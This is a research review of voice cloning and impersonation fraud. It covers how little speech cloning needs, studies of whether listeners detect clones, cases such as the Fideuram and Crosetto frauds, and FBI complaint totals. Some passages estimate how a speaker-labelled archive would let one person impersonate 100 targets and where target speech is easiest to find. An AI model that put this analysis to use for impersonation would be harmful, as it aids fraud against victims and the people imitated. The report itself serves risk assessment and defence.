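Differences between the models before further training may explain much of the disagreement. The Turkish model is small, and 90% of its original training audio was synthetic, so its zero-shot clones may have left more room for improvement. If so, the advantage of further training should shrink as zero-shot systems get better.

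More training speech isn't always better, either. *ZeSTA* (2026) reports higher similarity after training on all of a speaker's recordings than on a tenth of them, but one speaker in the Turkish test scored 0.72 after training on 78 seconds and 0.68 after 580 seconds. Saygili and colleagues suspect that it matters more whether the training and comparison speech come from the same recording session. The economist's forty interviews come from forty sessions, with different microphones and rooms, so using all of them could have drawbacks as well as benefits.

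### Noise, echo and people talking at once

Public recordings are often of poor quality, which used to be a serious obstacle to cloning. *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) compared several systems on reference audio with increasing amounts of added noise. From the lowest noise level to the highest, VALL-E's word error rate rose from 9.84% to 12.61% and its similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.51. For the larger of the paper's two new models, the error rate rose only from 2.77% to 2.97% and similarity fell only from 0.88 to 0.85.

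Xiang and colleagues trained their system to produce clean speech from degraded reference audio, then tested it on real recordings. Similarity was 0.76 for recordings with background noise, 0.74 for those with echo and 0.77 for those with the muffled sound of a telephone line, and the word error rate never exceeded 1.61%. On a standard English test with cleaner recordings, similarity was 0.815. The two tests used different speakers, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much bad audio reduces similarity.

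Other systems are more sensitive to noise. Saygili and colleagues found that moderately loud background noise made their system skip between 29% and 49% of the words. Jin and colleagues tested 18 systems. About half made no more word errors than usual when the reference audio had background noise, but overlapping speech from other people degraded all of them. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026), cleaning up the recordings with software improved the predicted audio quality of the clones but made them less like the speaker.

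Overlapping speech is the main problem in podcasts, where people interrupt each other and laugh together. Du and colleagues consider raw episodes unsuitable for most voice-conversion research until software has split and labelled them. An archive that accurately marks each speaker's turns would help someone collect an hour of clean speech, though a person who needs only ten seconds can find them by listening.

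### The Famous Figures study

The best description of the work involved in preparing public speech is *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (Ali, Subramani and colleagues, 2025). To make better material for training and testing deepfake detectors, the University of Michigan team collected recordings of ten prominent people, including Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and Elon Musk. The dataset contains 26,500 genuine clips and 265,000 synthetic ones from ten cloning models.

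The study began with a carefully chosen list of YouTube videos, which gave each speaker's name, the kind of event, the date and the moment when that person began to speak. Software did most of the remaining work, extracting the sound, separating the speakers, transcribing the words and cutting the speech into clips averaging eight seconds. A speaker-labelled archive supplies almost exactly the same information as the list, so it would replace the part of the work that the study had not automated.

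Cutting the recordings also took several attempts. The researchers first cut them at fixed intervals, which often split sentences. They then tried cutting at pauses, and finally used the transcripts to find the ends of sentences. Ali and colleagues say that cutting at sentence boundaries preserved the flow of the speech, reduced noise in the clones and significantly improved their quality. But they give no before-and-after measurement, and they switched to better cloning models during the project, so the size of the benefit from cutting at sentence boundaries is unknown.

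The synthetic speech in the dataset has an average naturalness score of 3.69, as predicted by a program called NISQA-TTS rather than rated by listeners. The same program gave 3.06 to SpoofCeleb, an earlier dataset of cloned celebrity voices, and 2.80 to In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips from the internet. These comparisons can't show how much of the difference comes from careful preparation and how much from newer cloning models.

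The researchers needed far less speech as they changed methods. Training a model from scratch on one person took at least 24 hours of speech and about five days on three powerful graphics processors, and the result still sounded unnatural. Adapting an existing model took one to three hours of speech and worked much better. The newest models needed only a single clip and its transcript, and Ali and colleagues describe them as drastically better than two older models that had struggled to match a voice from one clip.

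The public recordings were much noisier than standard speech datasets, so the team tried audiobooks, with 5 to 10 hours per speaker. The clones sounded cleaner but monotonous, which didn't suit political speech. For the economist, interviews would likewise be a better source than an audiobook of her latest work, even if the audiobook had better sound.

Ali and colleagues describe which work people still had to do, but they don't report how many hours people spent on the list of videos.

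### Why an archive may add little

If 10 to 30 seconds capture most of a voice, an archive with 15 hours of the economist's speech gives a zero-shot system very little that one interview doesn't. That interview is easy to find when her name is in the title. Recordings of newsreaders are even easier to find, and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes their videos as readily available to attackers, even in the larger amounts that training requires. *Enkidu*, which proposes a protection against cloning, also assumes that the attacker can collect the victim's interviews, social media posts and podcasts.

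An impersonator who wants more speech could label it without an archive. Once the software was working, labeling forty episodes would take under ten minutes at the speed of the hobbyist's home-made voice index.

This argument is convincing for the ten people in the Famous Figures study. Anybody can find a clean recording of Barack Obama in a minute, and most people know his voice well enough to confirm that it is him. An archive could save a little time but would hardly make an impersonation more likely.

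### Where labels could make a difference

The argument is weaker for people whose voices are less familiar. Suppose the stranger has never heard the economist and finds a panel discussion with her and three other women. The title shows that she took part but not which voice is hers. Episode notes also often name people who don't speak, as Hollmann found. A label with a timestamp would show whether a person speaks and which voice is theirs, but if it is wrong, the stranger will clone the wrong panellist. Somebody planning a serious fraud would want to check the label, so it would save them less time.

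Labels matter most for people with few recordings, and for these people the short-clip results strengthen the case against archives. When cloning took 24 hours of speech, an official who had spoken only once, for three minutes at a conference, could not be cloned. Now three minutes is more than enough, so the remaining difficulty is finding the recording. A search of transcripts could find it even if only the host's introduction names her. This advantage is limited because archives also miss brief speakers. The 5% rule that Litterer and colleagues used would exclude her from any discussion longer than an hour.

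An archive might also contain the economist giving a lecture, arguing with a politician and joking with a friend, so an impersonator could choose a recording whose mood suits the fake. Wording may also be a guide to delivery. Chen and colleagues found that utterances with similar wording tend to have similar pitch, loudness and timing. They were closer to each other than to randomly chosen utterances in 62.6% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. A recording of her answering a question about inflation is therefore only a weak guide to how she would sound answering it again.

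The transcripts could help an impersonator more with the script than with the voice, and they could be useful even if the voice was cloned from a ten-second clip. They may add less for a well-known economist, whose articles, books and social media posts already show how she argues. For an executive or official who gives interviews but publishes little, the transcripts may be the best available record of how that person talks.

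### One target or a hundred

An archive could also make it practical to impersonate many people. The following figures are invented. Suppose that finding, checking and preparing one person's speech takes 40 minutes without an archive and two minutes with one. For 100 targets, the totals are

100 × 40 minutes = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours

100 × 2 minutes = 200 minutes, or about 3.3 hours

For a single target, the archive saves 38 minutes, which would hardly matter to someone hoping to steal a large sum. For 100 targets, it saves more than 63 hours, or about eight working days. Someone working alone might attempt a campaign of that size only with the archive.

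No published study appears to have measured this saving. A fair test would give participants a list of names, let half the participants use an archive, and time how long each group took to find usable speech from the right person. The list should include obscure people as well as famous ones, because the saving depends heavily on the 40 minutes that preparation takes without an archive. If the targets are so well known that it takes only five minutes, the saving falls to three minutes each, or five hours for all 100.

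Preparation is only part of the work. If writing the script, reaching the victim and collecting the money take another five hours per target, the archive cuts the total from 5 hours 40 minutes to 5 hours 2 minutes, a reduction of 11%. If software does most of that extra work and the stranger spends only five minutes per target on it, the total falls from 45 minutes to 7, a reduction of 84%. The archive therefore helps a largely automated campaign more than a carefully planned fraud against one company.

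Automation could also remove much of the archive's advantage, since a program that writes scripts and sends messages could find interviews and label the speakers too. The archive would then save a stranger computing time instead of working hours, and a few dozen episodes take little computing time. Processing podcasts as a whole takes far more. Litterer and colleagues' transcripts, for example, took 220,000 processor hours. Few impersonators would use that much computing time to find one official's three minutes at a conference, but the operator of a large archive may already have done the processing.

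## Whether people can tell a cloned voice from the real one

If the stranger plays someone a clone of the economist's voice, whether the listener believes it depends on how much it sounds like her and how human it sounds. A synthetic voice can be recognisably hers but obviously artificial, or sound human but like somebody else. Many listening studies measure only how human the voice sounds, not how closely it resembles the person being impersonated.

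### Sounding like her and sounding human

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested the two separately. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' instant service, using each person's recorded responses to two prompts. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person spoke in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic.

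| Pair of clips | How often the median listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

For the last kind of pair, a voiceprint model picked the other speaker whose voice was the closest match. The listeners could tell even these people apart, but they usually accepted a clone as the real person.

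In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, compared with 50% for guessing. A clone passed as real only 39% of the time, about half as often as it passed as the person it imitated. Part of this difference is probably because these listeners had been told that some clips were fake.

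### Separating ability from habit

An accuracy figure doesn't show how readily somebody answers "human". A listener who gives that answer every time gets all the real voices right and all the clones wrong. Psychologists deal with this by using two rates. The hit rate is the share of real voices that listeners call human, and the false-alarm rate is the share of synthetic voices that they call human. Together these give a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

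d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell the two kinds of voice apart, and a listener who identifies each kind correctly 84% of the time has a d′ of about 2.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 40 real voices and 40 clones of the same people, made with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners called 62% of the real voices human, and 58% of the clones:

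d′ = z(0.62) − z(0.58) = 0.31 − 0.20 ≈ 0.1

In a second experiment, with 50 new listeners, the rates were 72% and 70%. It also included synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person, and listeners called only 39% of those human. Copying a real speaker evidently made the voices more convincing, even to people who had never heard the original.

Barrington and colleagues used the same ElevenLabs service, but their listeners did noticeably better, which may be because the recordings differed. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, removed breaths and background noise from both the real and the cloned clips, and regenerated clones with audible faults. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous answers, some of them much longer. An impersonator preparing a voicemail or a video can also discard faulty clones, so the test by Lavan and colleagues may be more realistic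 for those uses.

### Results from 2026

The largest recent test is an online game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares its results with those of a similar game from 2021. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the earlier 72.9%, but only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, at 61.3%. A software detector that judged the same clips was right 94.5% of the time.

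Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. Their figures suggest that people have become both. If players had only become more inclined to answer "fake", they would have caught more fakes than before, but they caught slightly fewer. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell real clips from fake ones, fell from 1.2 to 0.9. The real clips had also changed, however. Some came from a collection published in 2022 and may have been harder to recognise as real.

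*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* comes closer to the case of a prominent speaker. Its researchers cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders, including Lester Holt of NBC and Sophie Raworth of the BBC, using at least an hour of speech from each. Thirty listeners heard roughly 15 seconds of each real voice, then correctly identified 70% of the real clips and 63% of the clones.

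| Test | Real voices called real | Fakes called real | d′ from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test of clones | 72% | 70% | 0.1 |
| Müller and Choong | 64% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Newsreader study | 70% | 37% | 0.9 |

The newsreader study used TorToise, an older, freely available cloning system, and Müller and Choong's fakes included many from older systems. The three tests whose clones all came from ElevenLabs have the lowest scores. Accuracy varied even more in the 12 earlier experiments that the newsreader study reviews, from 16%, for clips that mixed real and synthetic speech, to about 80%.

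Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played Lavan and colleagues' clips to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who did better than chance. These listeners had heard labelled examples and practised first, which may have helped. Their confidence in an answer about a voice did not indicate whether it was right. In the newsreader study, confident answers were slightly more likely to be correct.

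### Whether knowing the voice helps

Most of these experiments used voices the listeners didn't know. The economist's husband or podcast co-host might notice something a stranger would miss.

The clearest evidence comes from *Hello, It's Me* (2021), in which 200 Americans compared real clips with clones made from 30 seconds of speech. They rejected 50% of the clones of unfamiliar speakers, but 80% of the clones of Donald Trump and Michelle Obama. Some of this difference came from general suspicion, because they also accepted fewer pairs of real clips from Trump and Obama (76%, compared with 91% for unfamiliar speakers). The experiment included only two famous voices, and the clones were poor by current standards.

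Listeners who had just heard between 30 seconds and two minutes of a speaker did no better, also rejecting only 50% of the clones. This result suggests that someone who receives a suspicious message in the economist's voice would gain little from briefly listening to a real interview in an archive for comparison.

*Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) tested people who knew a voice from everyday life. The researchers cloned a university professor's voice and played real and fake clips to 102 people. Students who knew the professor in person detected 63% of the fakes, and students who knew the voice only from online lectures detected 55%. The professor's colleagues detected only 27%, the same as a group of mostly people who didn't know the voice. Familiarity alone can't explain this pattern, because the students were younger, worked with computers and may have tried harder.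 The scoring gave half weight to answers of "rather fake", so these percentages can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People seem to judge a cloned voice differently when they know the speaker. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Participants found a clone of their friend less trustworthy than the real recording, or about equally trustworthy. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings, perhaps because cloning systems smooth out accents and mannerisms. Similar smoothing may help listeners spot clones of unusual voices. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes an experiment in which people had trouble spotting clones of healthy voices but were better at spotting clones of disordered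 ones, because the system had failed to reproduce some of the disorder.

People who notice that a friend's voice sounds slightly wrong in a rating task may not hang up when they hear the same voice on a call. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes simulated scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person heard the other's cloned voice from a trusted number. The study found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive. However, it was small and relied on participants' accounts of the experience, so it can't show how often such calls would deceive other people.

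People may know a public figure's name but not their voice. Many people in finance may have read the economist's articles without ever hearing her speak, so they may trust her name but have no memory of her voice to compare with a clone. The same is true of the official with one recorded conference talk. An archive is most useful to an impersonator for people like this official, whose voices few listeners know well enough to notice a fake.

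### Why a real call may be harder

In most detection experiments, listeners know that some of the voices are fake. Someone answering the phone at work has no such warning, and people generally assume that what they hear is genuine until something makes them suspicious.

The second half of *Hello, It's Me* describes an experiment in which 14 computer science students joined a Zoom call, supposedly for interviews about speech recognition. One of the two interviewers used only synthetic clips of their own voice, with the cameras off. All 14 students answered questions asked in the synthetic voice, opened a website when asked and handed over their student ID numbers. The interviewer who spoke normally had told ten of them that the other was unwell. According to the paper, the four who had not heard this excuse were the only students who later said that something had sounded off. One explained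 that commenting on the voice would have been an insult.

People who suspect an ordinary telephone scam don't always refuse the caller either. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues made simulated scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that people often comply with such calls even while voicing doubts. A detection score is therefore a poor guide to how many people would do what the caller asks.

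Bhatti and colleagues also tested the openings of scam calls. They wrote four scripts of 10 to 15 seconds, about matters such as bank fraud and lottery prizes, and had human speakers and synthetic voices deliver each one both calmly and urgently. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, though they were often confident in their answers. The researchers interpret this as showing that listeners couldn't hear any difference, but people who couldn't should score about 50%. A score well below that suggests that the listeners relied on misleading cues. They looked for pauses and filler words as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both the human and synthetic voices. The experiment is weak evidence of how often an impersonation would succeed, because it used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, and no clones of particular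 people.

Poor sound quality is another misleading cue. Some participants in the German study said they judged by noise, echo or a tinny sound, although the researchers had deliberately degraded the real recordings. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiments mentioned background noise 79 times, but it had no significant effect on how well they did. On the phone, a poor line can explain away an odd voice, as a cold did on Zoom.

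Distraction may matter less than expected. In the newsreader study, people who had to watch for a sequence of digits while listening scored 66%, against 68% without the extra task, a difference that could easily be chance. They scored 75% when they watched news footage while listening, though this part always came last. Neither task recreated the pressure of a caller claiming that a payment must go out within ten minutes.

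Warnings and training have modest effects. In *Hello, It's Me*, mentioning fake speech made listeners more sceptical of most voices, but of the two famous ones, the effect was clear only for Trump's. In *Warning* (2023), playing examples of fakes beforehand raised listeners' scores from 73.8 to 75.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Müller and Choong's players were told the right answer after every clip and improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after 15. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not help them identify it.

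### Why a real call may be easier

Detecting a cloned voice is in one respect harder in the laboratory than on the phone, because most experiments play a few seconds of speech and allow no reply, while someone on the phone can keep the caller talking. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the experiment could not fully separate the two effects. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

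In the main experiment, six recordings were classified correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real, and five were unscripted, with hesitations and mouth clicks. Spontaneous speech may therefore help people recognise a genuine speaker more than it helps them expose a clone. An impersonator using live voice conversion can also hesitate naturally, because a person is speaking.

Asking questions also tests what the caller knows, which no experiment with isolated clips can measure. The stranger might sound exactly like the economist but not know what she and the listener discussed last Tuesday. Asking for her views on interest rates would be a much weaker test, because the stranger could find those in her podcast transcripts.

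### What recognising a voice is worth as evidence

The value of a listener's "that's her" depends on who else might be calling. Suppose that someone is 90% sure, before hearing the voice, that the caller is the economist. The odds are 9 to 1. Recognising the voice should multiply these odds by

(chance of recognising the real person) / (chance of recognising the impostor)

The median listener in Barrington and colleagues' study provides rough values for the ratio. If the only alternative is another woman with a similar voice, the ratio is 100% / 11%, or about 9, and the odds rise to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. If the alternative is a clone, the ratio is 100% / 83%, or 1.2, and the odds rise only to about 11 to 1, or 92%. Hearing the voice has then added two percentage points. These listeners compared two clips of a stranger back to back, so a close colleague working from memory might get a different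 ratio. But recognizing a voice was always good evidence because few people could imitate a particular voice well, and cloning removes that difficulty.

A voice that seems wrong isn't proof of a fake either. People sound different when they are lecturing, joking or ill, and unfamiliar listeners often take two recordings of one person for two people. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) also cites experiments with cloned voices in which accent differences biased judgements about whether two recordings came from the same speaker. Müller and Choong's players called 36% of real clips fake. If the real economist rings a journalist to correct a story, her voice alone may not convince the journalist.

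## Documented impersonations of officials, executives and experts

Since 2025, criminals have imitated the voices of an Italian minister, a corporate lawyer, the White House chief of staff, a Florida sheriff's officer and a podcast host. Nobody has publicly traced any of these imitations to a podcast archive, and investigators have not said which recordings the impersonators used. In some cases, it is uncertain whether the voice was synthetic.

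| Person imitated | Who heard the imitation, and how | Money lost | Who attributes the voice to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paolo Nastasi, lawyer | A bank chairman, by phone | About €95 million, more than half of it later recovered | Unnamed sources and an Italian newspaper |
| Guido Crosetto, Italian defence minister | Wealthy business owners, by phone | Nearly €1 million, later recovered | Italian officials |
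| Senior US officials, including Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio | Other officials, executives and their contacts, by phone and voice message | No figure published | The FBI and, for Wiles, unnamed people |
| Steve Moser, Florida sheriff's officer | A local resident, by voicemail | None reported | The county sheriff |
| Sanderson Jones, podcast host | Anyone who played his podcast | None reported, though the fake episodes earned $1,293 | A podcast about the case |

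### The Fideuram transfers

In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent help with a deal abroad. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the sender claimed that technical problems prevented Intesa from making the transfers itself. The sum was close to €100 million, which was normal for such a deal and which Fideuram, which manages about €450 billion, could easily afford.

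Someone then phoned Molesini, claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian arm of the international law firm A&O Shearman. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised his voice. The caller offered to act as intermediary, and emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details. Molesini asked the finance director to go ahead, and Fideuram sent about €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. The real Nastasi knew nothing about this, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

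The cloned voice confirmed a request that had already arrived through another channel. Il Post compares the case with a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that cost $25 million. An employee there was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction until a video conference with a fake finance chief reassured them.

Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had left. A bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back, and prosecutors in Milan and Lisbon found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank. At least €36 million is still missing, and the thieves have converted it into cryptocurrency. These amounts add up to €89 million, not €95 million, so at least one must be rough or out of date.

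Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. Il Post and il Giornale draw on the newspaper Corriere della Sera, which broke the story. The three articles agree closely but may all depend on the same few people. One of Reuters' sources said that Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe. Molesini, who resigned in March for what he called personal reasons, is not under investigation.

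Large frauds of this kind do not require a cloned voice. Il Giornale lists earlier frauds against Italian companies, including €5.5 million taken from the gambling company Sisal and €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and treats the cloned voice as the new element in the Fideuram case. Molesini might or might not have paid after the messages and emails alone, without a call that seemed to come from someone he knew.

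### A minister asks for ransom money

A year earlier, callers posing as the staff of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, had phoned some of the country's richest people. They said the government needed help to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. A voice like Crosetto's then said that the ministry could not pay the ransom itself, but that the Bank of Italy would reimburse the money. The calls appeared to come from the numbers of Crosetto's real staff, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or contributed to harm.

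The oil businessman Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) also names the families that own the drug company Menarini and the gunmaker Beretta among those who complained to prosecutors. The family behind the supermarket chain Esselunga complained a little later. The callers had also contacted the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Prada's Patrizio Bertelli.

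Moratti is the only one of these six targets known to have paid, but one in six is a poor estimate of how often the trick worked. Targets who hung up quickly had little reason to tell the police, and some who paid may have been too embarrassed to report it.

The callers later asked Moratti for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025). Investigators found his first payment in a Dutch bank account and blocked it. Il Giornale reports that he eventually got almost all of it back. ANSA (2025) reported that prosecutors were investigating two foreign citizens.

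A defence ministry official said that "the minister's voice was reproduced", and other officials said AI had apparently been used. Most of the callers posed as staff, whose voices the targets presumably did not know, so only Crosetto's voice had to sound familiar.

### Messages from senior American officials

On May 15, 2025, the FBI warned that since April, impersonators had been posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. The impersonators built rapport, then tried to get into the recipient's personal accounts, for example with a malicious link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging service. One official's account can contain the private numbers of many others, so each account they broke into could give them new targets.

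The FBI did not say how many people had received the messages or whether criminals or a foreign government were responsible, and it did not immediately answer reporters' questions, according to techpartner.news' *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*.

The FBI issued a second warning on December 19. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dates the activity back to 2023, two years earlier than the first warning had suggested. The impersonators posed as White House and Cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and also approached officials' relatives and friends.

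According to the FBI, the impersonator usually begins with a text message and a short conversation on a subject the target knows well, then almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There the impersonator might mention a possible meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. Later requests include a copy of a passport, a money transfer, an introduction to somebody else, or a code that gives the impersonator access to the target's contact list.

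The impersonators in this campaign mostly sent recorded voice messages, so they did not have to answer questions on the spot. Opening a conversation requires some knowledge of the target, which transcripts could supply, a use separate from voice cloning. If the economist were the target rather than the person imitated, her podcast interviews would show which subjects she likes to discuss. The FBI does not explain how the impersonators chose their subjects.

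The best-documented American case involves Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. In late May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business leaders had received texts and calls from someone posing as her. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the report, the impersonator seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone, though the calls did not come from her number. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked her contacts. This would have given the impersonator the private numbers of some of the country's most influential people, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out.

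Some recipients believed the messages, according to Salon (2025). One message asked for a list of people whom Trump could pardon. Other recipients became suspicious because the impersonator asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer, a detail quoted in The Daily Wire's *FBI Investigating Attempt To Impersonate Trump Chief Of Staff*. A better voice clone would not have prevented this mistake, because the impersonator lacked knowledge that Wiles should have had.

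In July, Fortune (2025) reported a similar imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and described him as the second high-level Trump official to be imitated this way, after Wiles.

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (June 2025) advises people to listen for a flat tone, unexpected background noise and choppy sentences. The listening experiments suggest that background noise, at least, is not a reliable sign. The FBI also tells people to listen closely, but acknowledges that a clone and the real person can sound "nearly identical". Both agencies recommend contacting the person through a channel already known to be genuine.

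### A sheriff's officer in Florida

*Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes the impersonation of someone much less prominent than a minister or a member of the White House staff. In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in what the police say was a clone of Steve Moser's voice. The scammers also used Moser's picture. The call was a common type of scam in which a supposed officer tells people that they have missed jury duty or that there is a warrant for their arrest.

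Cole calls Moser the county sheriff, but the article also quotes a Sheriff Chris Blackmon and relies on a local television report about a sheriff's captain. Moser is therefore probably one of Blackmon's officers. A captain has presumably made far fewer public recordings than a cabinet minister, but local news and police videos could easily contain the few seconds of speech needed to clone a voice.

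It's not obvious what the scammers gained by copying Moser's voice. Residents who had never heard him speak could not have noticed a wrong voice, so his name and picture might have been enough to fool them. A cloned voice would help with people who had met him or who looked up a video of him before calling back.

Blackmon's statement is the only published evidence of cloning, and the article mentions no loss. Cole also found recent reports of similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania, in which some callers reportedly sounded like local officers. These reports do not mention AI. The scammers may be cloning police voices across several states, or the callers may have sounded like officers because they spoke slowly and firmly about a warrant.

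### Fakes published to many people

All of these impersonators contacted people privately, whereas thousands of people can hear a published fake, including some who know the speaker well.

Sanderson Jones had stopped making his podcast because it earned almost nothing. Somebody then broke into his podcast account, moved the show to another hosting company, RSS.com, cloned his voice and kept releasing episodes. Podnews' *The cloned podcast that carried on publishing* (2026) summarises the story, which Jones told on the podcast Hyperfixed. The fake episodes said things he would never say, and they earned $1,293 at RSS.com. After Hyperfixed got involved, RSS.com paid the money to Jones and helped him recover the show.

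The sum is tiny compared with Fideuram's loss, but the fake appeared in Jones's own feed, an advantage few others have. Subscribers had no reason to doubt its source. An archive that collects episodes automatically would have filed the fake episodes under Jones's name, and comparing voiceprints would probably not have exposed them, since good clones can score as high as genuine recordings of the same person. The archive could then mislead an investigator who used it as a source of genuine speech.

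Hundreds of fake videos of John Mearsheimer and Yanis Varoufakis appeared on channels that neither man controlled. Viewers do not necessarily lose money, but they come away with false beliefs about what the professors think, and the professors have to keep denying opinions they never expressed.

A lecture is also harder for a cloning system to fake than a phone call. Nastasi's impersonator had to sound right for one conversation, but a fake lecture may run for half an hour, and regular viewers know how the real lecturer paces an argument. Longer reference audio should therefore help more with lectures, since it mainly improves pace and intonation. But complete lectures by well-known academics are easy to find on video sites, usually with only one person speaking, so labels would save very little work.

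Published fakes can be profitable even if nearly everybody ignores them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Americans filed 4,356 complaints about AI-related investment fraud with the FBI in 2025 and lost $632 million, or about $145,000 per complaint. Suppose that a fake video of the economist recommending an investment gets 50,000 views, and that one viewer in 10,000 falls for it and loses that amount:

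50,000 / 10,000 × $145,000 = $725,000

The average probably overstates a typical victim's loss, because people who lose a few hundred dollars often don't complain. Even if each victim lost only a tenth of the average, the video would bring in $72,500, although 49,995 of its viewers paid nothing. A private caller gets nothing if the one intended victim doesn't pay.

Scammers can also use a public fake to find victims for private calls. In July 2026, the FBI warned about AI-generated videos of one of its senior leaders. The videos encouraged scam victims to report their losses on a website that imitated the FBI's complaint site. The form had fields for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, followed by a message that someone would be in touch. The responses would give the scammers a list of people who had been deceived before and the amounts they had lost.

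### How anyone knows that the voice was synthetic

If the real Nastasi did not phone Molesini, somebody imitated him, but that does not establish how. The caller could have been a talented mimic or a man who happened to sound like Nastasi.

The rates at which Barrington and colleagues' median listener accepted clones and natural soundalikes as the real person give a rough idea of how much Molesini's recognition adds:

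83% / 11% ≈ 7.5

Recognition therefore multiplies the odds that the voice was a clone rather than a natural soundalike by about 7.5. The ratio might differ for someone who knew the speaker, as Molesini did, and a professional mimic would be more convincing than a chance soundalike. Cloning is still the more plausible explanation, mainly because cloning software is cheap and few people can imitate a particular lawyer.

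A recording would be much better evidence. Moser's voicemail and Jones's fake episodes exist as sound files, and so do the voice messages the FBI describes, unless the recipients deleted them. An analyst could compare these with genuine speech. But most people don't record their phone calls, and no recording of the calls to Molesini or Moratti has become public. Without a recording, the belief that the voice was synthetic depends on the victim's memory and what investigators later find on the suspects' computers.

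News reports can make the evidence seem firmer than it is. Krebs on Security and SecurityWeek both wrote that the calls in Wiles's name may have involved AI, and Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles* reported that government officials believed they did. All three took their information about the voice from one Wall Street Journal article, which relied on unnamed sources. Six weeks later, Fortune called the incident AI-driven. That may be right, but the claim came without any published analysis of the audio.

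### What the official fraud totals count

Individual cases cannot show how common voice impersonation is. The closest thing to a national count for the United States comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects public reports of online crime. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the FBI's first annual report on these complaints to track AI separately.

| Category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | What it covers |
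|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | Every type of online crime |
| AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million | Complaints of any type that refer to AI |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | Posing as a government official to collect or extort money |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | Tricking people into transfers through compromised email, phone numbers or meeting apps |

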